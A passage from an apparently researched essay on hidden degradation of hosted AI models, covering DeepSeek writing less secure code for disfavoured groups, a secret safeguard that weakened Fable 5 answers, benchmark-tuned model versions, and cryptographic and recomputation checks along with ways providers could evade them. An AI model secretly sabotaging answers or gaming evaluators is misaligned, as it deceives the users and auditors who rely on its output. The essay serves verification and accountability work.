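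The figure for Tibet is weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each combination, so the number with vulnerabilities rose from about 48 to 68. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so CrowdStrike should expect three or four such gaps among 120 comparisons. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code, which is more persuasive. Chance can't explain the refusals, since Western models almost always wrote the code for the Falun Gong.

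Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarizes several explanations from a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's earlier results. DeepSeek might be sabotaging China's opponents, or trying especially hard to please American customers. The model's training data might have included less code from places like Tibet, or the model might have learned by itself to treat certain groups as enemies. CrowdStrike found the highest rate of flawed code, 42.1%, in code for the Islamic State, which many developers would not want a model to help at all.

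CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behavior causes bad behavior elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to meet this requirement may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. The experiment can't rule out a shortage of training data as the cause, because every place or group on CrowdStrike's list of geopolitical triggers, apart from the United States, is politically charged. If the code also became less secure for customers in less politically charged places, such as Bhutan or Bolivia, politics would be a less likely cause.

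CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could have caused the difference. An auditor who finds a quality gap between two accounts on a service hosting an open-weight model can also run the published weights independently. If the gap remains, the host probably didn't create it.

### When evaluators can't separate the model from the filter

Sayash Kapoor objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard in June 2026 because of its effect on outside evaluators, who measure what models can do. If a provider secretly limits some answers, these evaluators can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or the filter, so nobody can trust their results.

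Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of AI research tasks. It might be able to solve only 60% of them, or it might be able to solve 80% but have a filter that spoils a quarter of its correct answers. A government that wants to know whether AI can speed up AI development needs to distinguish these cases, because the developer's staff may be using the same model without the filter. The June safeguard covered the subject that such an evaluation would have tested.

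The 60% may be misleading even for an evaluator who only wants to know what customers receive. A filter may catch a larger or smaller share of benchmark questions than of ordinary requests, and the provider can adjust it the day after the test. The essay on Fable's safeguards adds that a hidden filter could gradually expand. Users might notice the model getting worse without knowing whether the filter was responsible.

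A visible fallback lets evaluators measure the filter's effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch with the fallback switched on and found that Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 had therefore answered about 38% of the questions correctly. If the filter had been hidden, Vals AI would have had only one score and could not have separated the filter's effect from the model's own performance.

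On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find it. They found that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the filter lowered the pass rate.

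The reason that programs receive with each refusal is easier to use. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says it can include the policy area involved. The testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, records the reason and can retry the request on another model. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Fable scored 35.03% on five AI research and development tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 32.10%. A hidden safeguard like the one in June could have made Fable look weaker than Opus on these tasks, and Vals AI would have had no record of the interference.

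### A special version for the testers

A provider can also mislead evaluators by giving them a version that does better on the test than the one customers receive. When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score was for an "experimental chat version" (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025), which was different from the version that anyone could download.

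The more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published show that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The public model was better than this rank suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking when it was released. LMArena's voters reward a pleasant style as well as ability, and Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

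Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that LMArena did not expressly forbid customized models. But nothing on the leaderboard warned readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized, and announced a change to its rules.

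Outsiders could confirm this difference because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version. With a closed model, an evaluator can rerun part of its test from an ordinary account that the provider doesn't know is the evaluator's. This is a paired-account audit in which the accounts differ only in whether the provider can recognize the tester. It needs just as many tasks, and the questions must be new to the provider.

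## Can hardware or cryptography prove which model answered?

If an auditor sees only answers, the provider can give the auditor a better version of the model than customers get. The provider could remove doubt about which version answered by supplying evidence with each answer, such as a signed report from secure hardware, a mathematical proof of the computation, or data that lets someone else recompute it. Such evidence can cover a single answer, unlike the statistical tests that customers run. But zkLLM and TOPLOC, two systems that produce this evidence, need the provider's cooperation, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in AI services.

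### A fingerprint of the model

All of these methods need a fixed reference to check against. The provider creates one by publishing a commitment, usually a hash, which is a short string computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama model into 64 characters, and changing one weight produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so the provider can't later pass off other weights as the originals. Outsiders also can't recover the weights from the hash, so a company can commit to a model that it keeps secret.

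If a provider hashed a one-line hidden instruction, a rival could discover it by hashing thousands of likely instructions until one matched. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeps the number secret.

A provider can also hash the weights in small pieces, hash those results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the provider reveal one piece later and prove that it belonged to the committed file. For a million pieces, the proof needs 20 extra hashes.

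A commitment alone doesn't prove which model produced an answer, because a provider could publish the hash of its best model and run another. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) also notes that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". For Llama, anyone can hash the files Meta publishes and compare the result with the provider's hash. With a closed model, customers can learn only that the weights are the same as last week's or other customers', and only if everyone sees the same published hash.

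### Secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. Recent Nvidia AI chips have one too. Remote attestation uses this protection to tell a distant user which software is running. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint that works this way:

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. The result is the measurement.
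2. The start-up software checks the rest of the disk, including the program that runs the model. A changed program would fail this check, and a changed check would alter the measurement.
3. The program hashes the model's weights and confirms that they match the hash that belongs to the model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key inside the protected area and publishes the other.
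5. The processor signs a report of the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip maker.
6. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with one computed from the published program. It also confirms that its connection uses the key that belongs to the attested program.

Without the check on the connection, a provider could show a genuine report from a machine running the published program while a different machine answered. The program must be public so users can work out the expected measurement, but the weights can stay secret.

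The protection slows the machine because data must travel between the processor and the AI chip in encrypted form. Cai and colleagues measured the effect with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With one request at a time, the machine produced 99 tokens per second instead of 117, a loss of 15%. With 64 requests at once, the loss was only 3%, though users waited 16% longer for the first token. Commercial providers usually serve many users together, so their loss in output would be closer to 3%.

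Later measurements vary more. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that H100s lost 4% to 8% of their output, and that the loss shrank as the number of requests grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21% longer with one model and 27% to 30% longer with another. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and found that they lost only 1% to 3% of their output with a carefully configured system, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they published the high ones too. The range suggests that attestation reduces output only slightly for a provider with skilled engineers, but could reduce it much more for a small host that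 uses default settings.

Users of an attested service must trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that they rely on the maker's secret keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. Song adds that the approach ties a service to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. That is a serious obstacle for Claude, which Anthropic serves partly on TPUs.

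### Proving the computation

A provider can use cryptography to prove, without trusted hardware, that the committed weights, applied to the user's prompt, produce exactly the answer the user received. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the whole computation.

Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Suppose a table has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the input is (4, 5). The correct results are 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 and 1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 19. Before seeing any input, a checker picks two secret random numbers, say 3 and 7, and uses them to combine the rows:

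3 × (2, 1) + 7 × (1, 3) = (13, 24)

The checker can then test the results by computing two sums:

13 × 4 + 24 × 5 = 172

3 × 13 + 7 × 19 = 172

If the provider had claimed 13 and 18, the second sum would have been 165. The check saves no multiplications on such a small table, but for a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, each check takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million.

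Proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to every step of the model. The provider first commits to its intermediate results, and a hash of those commitments determines the random numbers, so changing a result to suit the random numbers also changes those numbers. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. To achieve this, the provider mixes random values into the numbers the checker sees, so that they still satisfy the equations but reveal nothing about the weights.

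Proofs have become much faster. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) proved a whole sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip. Computing the same tokens without a proof takes about two seconds.

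Also in November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company developed with academic cryptographers. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token, while keeping the weights secret. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different checking method, cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and about 21 seconds to check the proof. Solberg's figures imply about 9 seconds of proving per prompt when prompts are proved in batches of 24.

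The table compares recent proofs. The zkLLM figure comes from a new measurement in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System and model | What the provider proved | Proving time | Compared with ordinary computation | Keeps weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Not reported | Yes |
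| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds | 70 to 95 times | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times | No |
| Seal, Then Sample, Llama-2 with 70 billion weights | 5 of the 163 parts of one run | 1,259 seconds | Not reported | No |

The FlashProve overhead figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different machines. Even small models are slow to prove without a suitable AI chip. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the largest of three GPT-2 models took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors for only 16 tokens of text.

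Sable has lower overhead, but each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it covers only one token and doesn't check random sampling. It also accepts a reply that the provider cut short.

Both systems also change the model slightly, because they need exact whole-number arithmetic and providers normally run models with rounded decimals. Solberg built a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, which agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the whole-number versions stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A customer would get a valid proof of the altered model's answer, but a provider that keeps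 serving the original can't always prove what it served.

### Proving only some of the work

Proving an answer takes 50 times as much computation as producing it normally, so few providers would prove every answer. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5% to the total computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes a hash of its model and returns a cryptographic commitment to the model's internal scores with every answer. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer demands a proof only after receiving an answer, when the commitment prevents the provider from switching to the real model. If the provider uses another model for 10% of answers, 29 such demands give a 95% chance of catching it at least once, assuming that it can't guess which customers are auditors.

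Lim and Yong instead prove randomly chosen parts of the computation behind a single answer. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, they always proved the first and last parts and chose three of the other 161 at random. A provider that cheated in just one of those 161 parts would have a 1.9% chance of getting caught. An auditor would need about 160 audits of the same kind of cheating to have a 95% chance of catching it.

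The random choice of which parts the proof covers must also come from outside the provider. If it depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can change a detail, see which parts would be covered, and repeat until the choice misses the part where it cheated. Lim and Yong found that one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. They recommend that the auditor supply a fresh random number after the provider has committed.

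Song's FlashProve-Next also checks random samples, but it lets the provider run its normal arithmetic and allows small rounding differences at each step. This weakens the guarantee, so at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 20% roughly triples the work needed for a proof. Song argues that the default still catches the usual ways of saving money, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of its computation wrong. The system is at an early stage, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

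### Recomputing a sample of answers

Anyone with the model's weights can check an answer by recomputing it. This is faster than writing the answer because the checker can feed the model the prompt and the finished answer together and get the results for every token in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model can process text this way three to five times as fast as it can write it.

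TOPLOC records only the model's largest internal values because rounding differences between machines running the same model affect these values least. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and their positions, packed into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the saved ones.

A computer stores each value in two parts, like 4.2 × 10³. The exponent, here 3, gives the size, and the mantissa, here 4.2, gives the digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average where the exponents match. Across different chips and software, unaltered runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used another model.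 The method made no errors in their tests.

Lower precision is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues distinguished 32-bit from 16-bit arithmetic but found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect quantization.

A provider can also get round TOPLOC by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the real model over the finished text to produce the required values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider then pays the cost it wanted to avoid, but their own speed estimate suggests that it pays only part of that cost. If writing the answer costs a fifth as much with the cheap model as with the real one, and the extra pass costs a quarter as much, the provider still saves 55%.

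Token-DiFR, one of two methods in the DiFR paper, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Many programs choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score, multiplied by the temperature T, and taking the highest total:

total for token i = score i + T × noise i

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the checker knows the seed, it can generate the same noise and work out which token the provider should have chosen. Suppose that at temperature 1, "Queens" has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.1, while "New" has a score of 4.8 and noise of 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the provider should have chosen "New". If it chose "Queens", the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can change which token has the highest total only when two totals are almost equal, so the gaps it causes are very small. A different model causes larger gaps, and the checker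 averages the gaps over many tokens.

More than 98% of tokens from honest providers matched exactly. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit copies from 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's cached calculations for earlier text in 8 bits. The companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations as TOPLOC does and can detect a 4-bit copy from two tokens.

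Token-DiFR performed worse when the honest answers came from several kinds of chips. For one Qwen model, it then couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Answers from one widely used program also differed from the others about as much as answers produced with the 8-bit saving did, so the checker must decide whether to count that program's answers as honest.

These methods work only for people who have the model's weights and the full prompt. Token-DiFR also needs the provider to share its seed and its exact method of choosing tokens. Customers can avoid this requirement by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the sampling noise, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the real model only for those requests.

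The training project described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) paid strangers to generate answers on their own computers and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and the project penalized anyone whose work failed. Contributors didn't know which answers it would check, so they had a reason to be honest on all of them.

Later proposals try to remove some of these limits. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few that the checker picks. The checker needs only a commitment to the weights, but each proof reveals some of the weights. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a summary of the model's internal features before it learns what the checker will ask. This stops it from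 serving customers with one model and answering the check with another.

### What each method would catch

The table shows what the different kinds of evidence would catch if the provider changed the weights, the precision, the instructions or the activations.

| Change | Evidence about the weights only | Recomputation with TOPLOC or DiFR | Evidence about the whole configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
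| Different weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Lower precision | Caught if the stored weights change, but not if only the arithmetic does | DiFR catches 4-bit copies; TOPLOC may miss 8-bit ones | Caught |
| Hidden instruction | Missed | Usually caught if the checker recomputes without it | Caught unless the provider committed to it |
| Steering vector on some topics | Missed | Probably caught, but only if the sample includes those topics | Caught unless the provider committed to it |

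The entries on steering vectors are inferences from how the methods work, since neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested one. A strong vector should change the activations that TOPLOC records, but a weak one might not change them enough to be detected. Ong and colleagues expect small changes to instructions or weights to be hard to detect too.

A check of the weights can't detect hidden instructions or steering vectors, because neither changes the weights. Attestation can't detect them either if the measured program loads them from an unmeasured file. Attesting the model also gives little protection if requests pass through an unattested router, which can alter them or send them elsewhere.

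Sable fixes the whole prompt and the formula for every step as well as the weights, so an added instruction or vector would make the proof fail. But most providers of closed models want to keep their instructions secret. They could prove that the model received some hidden text before the user's question, but users would also need to know that the text hadn't changed. Song's system therefore commits to the hidden instructions, number formats and sampling rule along with the weights.

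Even a commitment to the whole configuration wouldn't have exposed the original Fable 5 safeguard. Anthropic could have included the filter and the method of weakening answers in the configuration, then correctly proved that every weakened answer followed from it. Customers would have known that Anthropic was using one unchanged configuration for everyone, but a rule inside it could still have singled some of them out. They would have needed a description from Anthropic, or an independent inspector allowed to read the rules, to learn what the rules did.

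Checking the bill for hidden reasoning requires separate evidence. CoIn, which *From Models to Services* also describes, lets users check the provider's token count against a hash tree built from fingerprints of the hidden tokens. It also tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. CoIn detected fabricated reasoning up to 94.7% of the time.

### The same model can still be a bad one

A provider can prove that it ran a model exactly as promised even if the model is useless. In early experiments by Lim and Yong, a poor setting rounded some of a small model's internal values to 12 bits, and the model wrote nonsense. A proof that this version had run correctly would still have been valid. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the problem, and Lim and Yong now report how closely a model matches its original separately from whether the proof is sound.

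Attestation has the same limit when the software is faulty. If the 2025 bug that made Anthropic's servers discard the most likely token had been in an attested program, the hardware would have kept signing accurate reports that the program was running. Recomputation is more likely to find such a fault, provided the checker's software doesn't share it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by making a program choose one token in 100 at random from the model's top candidates. Token-DiFR detected the fault in a small Llama model from a modest number of tokens, but detected it less easily in a larger Qwen model. Developers could use Token-DiFR on their own traffic, since they have the weights and the seeds.

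### Who offers such evidence?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of the AI features on its phones and computers, already uses attestation. A device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple designs the chips in those servers, so customers have to trust it as both provider and chip maker.

The startup Attestable announced a commercial proof service on August 11, 2026, along with $20 million in funding. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the service handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time and uses whole-number arithmetic for the largest calculations. The company says that both limits are temporary and that its speed measurements, made on a single H100, are early results.

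Anthropic has released FlashProve's code for others to use but calls the work "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The published tests used Llama 4 Maverick, so they don't let customers check answers from Claude.

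## Which laws and contracts already apply?

Few customers can get technical proof of which model answered them, so most depend on consumer protection law and on their contract with the provider. Most of these rules are older than chatbots. How well they cover each kind of hidden degradation depends largely on what the provider told its customers.

### Deception under US law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under an FTC (1983) policy statement, a company's conduct is deceptive if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

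An omission is deceptive only if it is likely to leave customers with a false belief, not just because they would have liked the information. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually misled. Its policy statement on deception cites two cases with different outcomes. In one, a dealer sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without revealing how earlier users had treated them. The FTC found this misleading because buyers would assume that such a car had not had hard use. In the other, a company sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska. The FTC dismissed the complaint because its lawyers had no evidence that buyers took the goods for the handmade work of Alaska Natives.

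The FTC can consider a practice deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable customers. If a company aims a product at experts, the agency considers what those experts would know. A notice that a model uses "4-bit weights" might adequately inform engineers but not the general public.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it usually treats information about quality and performance as material too. It takes customers' preferences as given, so a programmer who prefers a full-precision model would need to prove only that the difference would have affected their choice, not that the 8-bit copy gives worse answers.

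According to the statement, the FTC is more hesitant to bring cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who needs repeat business has little reason to lie about them. AI answers are cheap and people buy them often, but they are hard to judge, so the argument for restraint is weaker here.

A practice can also be unfair under the Act without being deceptive, if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC once used this provision to write a rule requiring sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of how well it works. Buyers couldn't protect themselves because they had no standard way to compare products. AI users have a similar problem, but without a similar rule for AI, the FTC would have to argue each case separately.

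### The AT&T case

The FTC has already taken action against one company for quietly reducing a service that customers were paying for. AT&T Mobility sold "unlimited" smartphone data plans, but in 2011 it began to slow, or throttle, connections on those plans once a customer had used a certain amount of data in a billing period, sometimes as little as 2 gigabytes. In its complaint of October 28, 2014, the FTC (2014) alleged that speeds often fell by 80% to 90%, and that AT&T had throttled at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times.

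The FTC charged that AT&T had changed the terms of the plans while customers were still under contract, and had not properly told renewing customers about the throttling. AT&T's own records supported the case, showing that people in its focus groups had objected that "unlimited should mean unlimited" and that thousands of customers had complained. Customers who canceled after being throttled had to pay termination fees, typically several hundred dollars.

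The two sides then spent years arguing about whether the FTC could bring the case. The Act exempts common carriers, such as telephone companies, and AT&T argued that the exemption covered everything it did. Kelley Drye's *AT&T To Pay $60M to Settle 2014 FTC Data Throttling Complaint* (2019) reports that a district court rejected this argument in 2015, three appeals judges accepted it in 2016, and a larger group of judges on the appeals court rejected it in 2018. AT&T settled for $60 million in November 2019, before any court had decided whether it deceived its customers. Mealey's (2019) reports that a judge approved the settlement on December 4.

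The money went to partial refunds. Shared equally among 3.5 million customers, it would have come to about $17 each.

For AI providers, the more relevant part of the settlement may be what AT&T must disclose. AT&T can't advertise the speed or amount of its data unless it discloses every important restriction. The FTC's guidance for businesses explains that the restriction must appear close to the claim, and a hyperlink or pop-up isn't enough. According to Mondaq's *AT&T Enters Into $60 Million Settlement With FTC Over Unlimited Claims*, the notice must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand.

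A chatbot subscriber whose provider quietly lowers the reasoning effort at busy times is in much the same position as AT&T's customers. The subscriber pays the same price for a service with the same name and gets less of it. A rule disclosed on page 200 of a system card is no closer to the advertisement than AT&T's restrictions were.

But "unlimited" is a definite promise, and AI developers rarely make one about quality. "Our most capable model" could still be true of a model running at medium effort. The quality of one answer is also harder to measure than connection speed, which AT&T's customers could check themselves. This would hinder the FTC less than outside auditors, because the FTC can demand the provider's records. AI subscribers who pay by the month can also leave more easily than customers who face a termination fee, so they can more easily avoid the harm.

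The settlement binds only AT&T. It shows what the FTC would argue, but no court ruled on the deception charge, so a judge might not accept that argument. The FTC would also find it harder to get refunds today. As the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains, the Supreme Court ruled in April 2021 that the FTC can't obtain money under Section 13(b) of the Act, which had been its main way of doing so for first-time violations. It can still ask a court to stop a practice. But unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC generally has to win a case within the agency and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent before it can get refunds.

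### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has not said that weakened answers are part of the investigation. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on September 30 that the agency had confirmed it was investigating these and other AI companies. The article links the investigation to recent incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites.

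On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subject was potential consumer protection violations and declined to comment further.

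The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

Documents about safeguards could well include some about the hidden Fable 5 safeguard, and marketing documents could include claims about quality, but this is speculation. The subpoenas came before the November sabotage accusations, so they can't be a response to them.

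Past AI cases don't settle how the FTC would treat a provider that silently reduced a model's quality. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes Operation AI Comply, the FTC's 2024 campaign against fake-review tools, claims about an "AI Lawyer" and schemes that promised an income from AI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2025 that the agency had repeatedly acted against false claims about what AI products can do. A weakened model is a harder case because it may still do what the advertisement claims for most customers most of the time.

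US states can also sue under their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Consumer rights in the European Union

European consumers have more specific rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, known as the Digital Content Directive. It sets out what a digital service must deliver and what consumers can do if it doesn't. Member states have applied it since January 1, 2022.

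Article 7 requires the service to match the description, quality and functions set out in the contract. Even if the contract doesn't mention quality, Article 8 requires the service to perform as such services normally do and as the consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account the provider's public statements. A provider can go below this standard only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortfall and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. Publishing a system card that the consumer never opened would not meet that condition.

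Under Article 12, if a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, the provider has to prove that the service met the required standard. This suits AI well because consumers see only the answers, not the provider's logs. But consumers must still notice that something is wrong, and they may not if the answers are only slightly worse.

In the European Union, Article 19 covers deliberate changes to a service during a subscription, beyond those needed to keep it up to standard. The provider may make such a change only if the contract permits it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra for it, and the provider clearly informs the consumer. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to cancel without charge. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the provider lets the consumer keep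 the old version at no extra cost.

Otherwise, the consumer can ask the provider to fix a substandard service and, if that fails, claim a price reduction or cancel. The reduction would often be small. If a €20 monthly subscription was worth a quarter less for 10 of 30 days, the consumer would get back about €1.67. Few people would sue for that, but consumer organizations can bring a joint claim on behalf of many subscribers.

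A separate law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, prohibits companies from misleading consumers. Under Article 7, a company breaks the law if it leaves out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Providing the information unclearly or too late also counts as an omission. The directive covers decisions to keep a product as well as decisions to buy one, so a company could be breaking the law if a subscriber renews every month without knowing about a reduction in quality. National authorities can require the company to back up its factual claims with evidence.

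Both directives protect only consumers. The European Parliament's *Contracts for the supply of digital content* describes the first as applying to contracts between professionals and consumers. A freelance programmer who subscribes to Claude only for work generally doesn't qualify, although member states may extend the protection to small businesses.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives some businesses a right to information about AI models, but not to a particular level of quality. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products. The documentation must allow them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must include the number of weights, the permitted uses and the maximum input length. The developer may protect its trade secrets.

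This duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that publish their weights under an open license are exempt unless the Act classifies the model as posing a systemic risk.

A filter that weakens answers on certain subjects could count as a limitation that customers need to know about. But the Act refers to limitations of the model, and a developer could argue that the filter is part of the service built around the model. Even if the filter is covered, the developer has to describe the limitation in advance, not label each answer it affects.

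Article 53 mostly doesn't apply to hosts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is very large. The suggested threshold is one-third of the computation used for the original training. Quantizing a model takes a tiny fraction of that, so a host can serve a compressed copy without legally becoming the model's developer.

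### What contracts promise

Business customers depend mostly on their contracts, which tend to promise less than the advertising. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard consumer terms have long offered the service "as is" and kept the right to change it, and business contracts often contain similar language. Some business contracts also guarantee that the service will match its documentation. That guarantee might not have helped a Fable 5 customer in June. If the system card counted as documentation, a weakened answer matched it.

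An "as is" clause limits what a customer can claim under the contract, but it doesn't settle whether the company deceived anyone. The FTC warns in its policy statement that routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message. In the EU, a contract can't remove a consumer's rights under the Digital Content Directive.

In many cloud contracts, the provider also promises a certain level of availability, such as 99.9% of requests, and gives the customer a credit if it falls short. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google generally count server errors as failures in these agreements. Suppose a customer sends a million requests in a month and 2,000 return errors. Availability is 99.8%, so the customer gets a credit. If the provider instead answers 300,000 of the requests with a cheaper model and none return errors, the customer gets no credit because availability is 100%.

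Programmers can protect themselves against some changes by requesting a pinned version, a fixed release of a model such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", the name in the Codex log. A name without a date may point to a newer release next month. Pinning normally fixes the weights but not the software and hardware that run the model. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same weights throughout August 2025, yet faulty software still put Thai characters in its answers. Model developers also eventually retire old versions.

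A program can learn more about how a particular request was handled from fields in the reply, such as the model name, the service tier or the reason for a refusal. But these fields don't guarantee the precision of the weights or reveal hidden instructions or steering vectors. Under Fable 5's original safeguard, the model name would have been accurate in every reply, because Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers itself.

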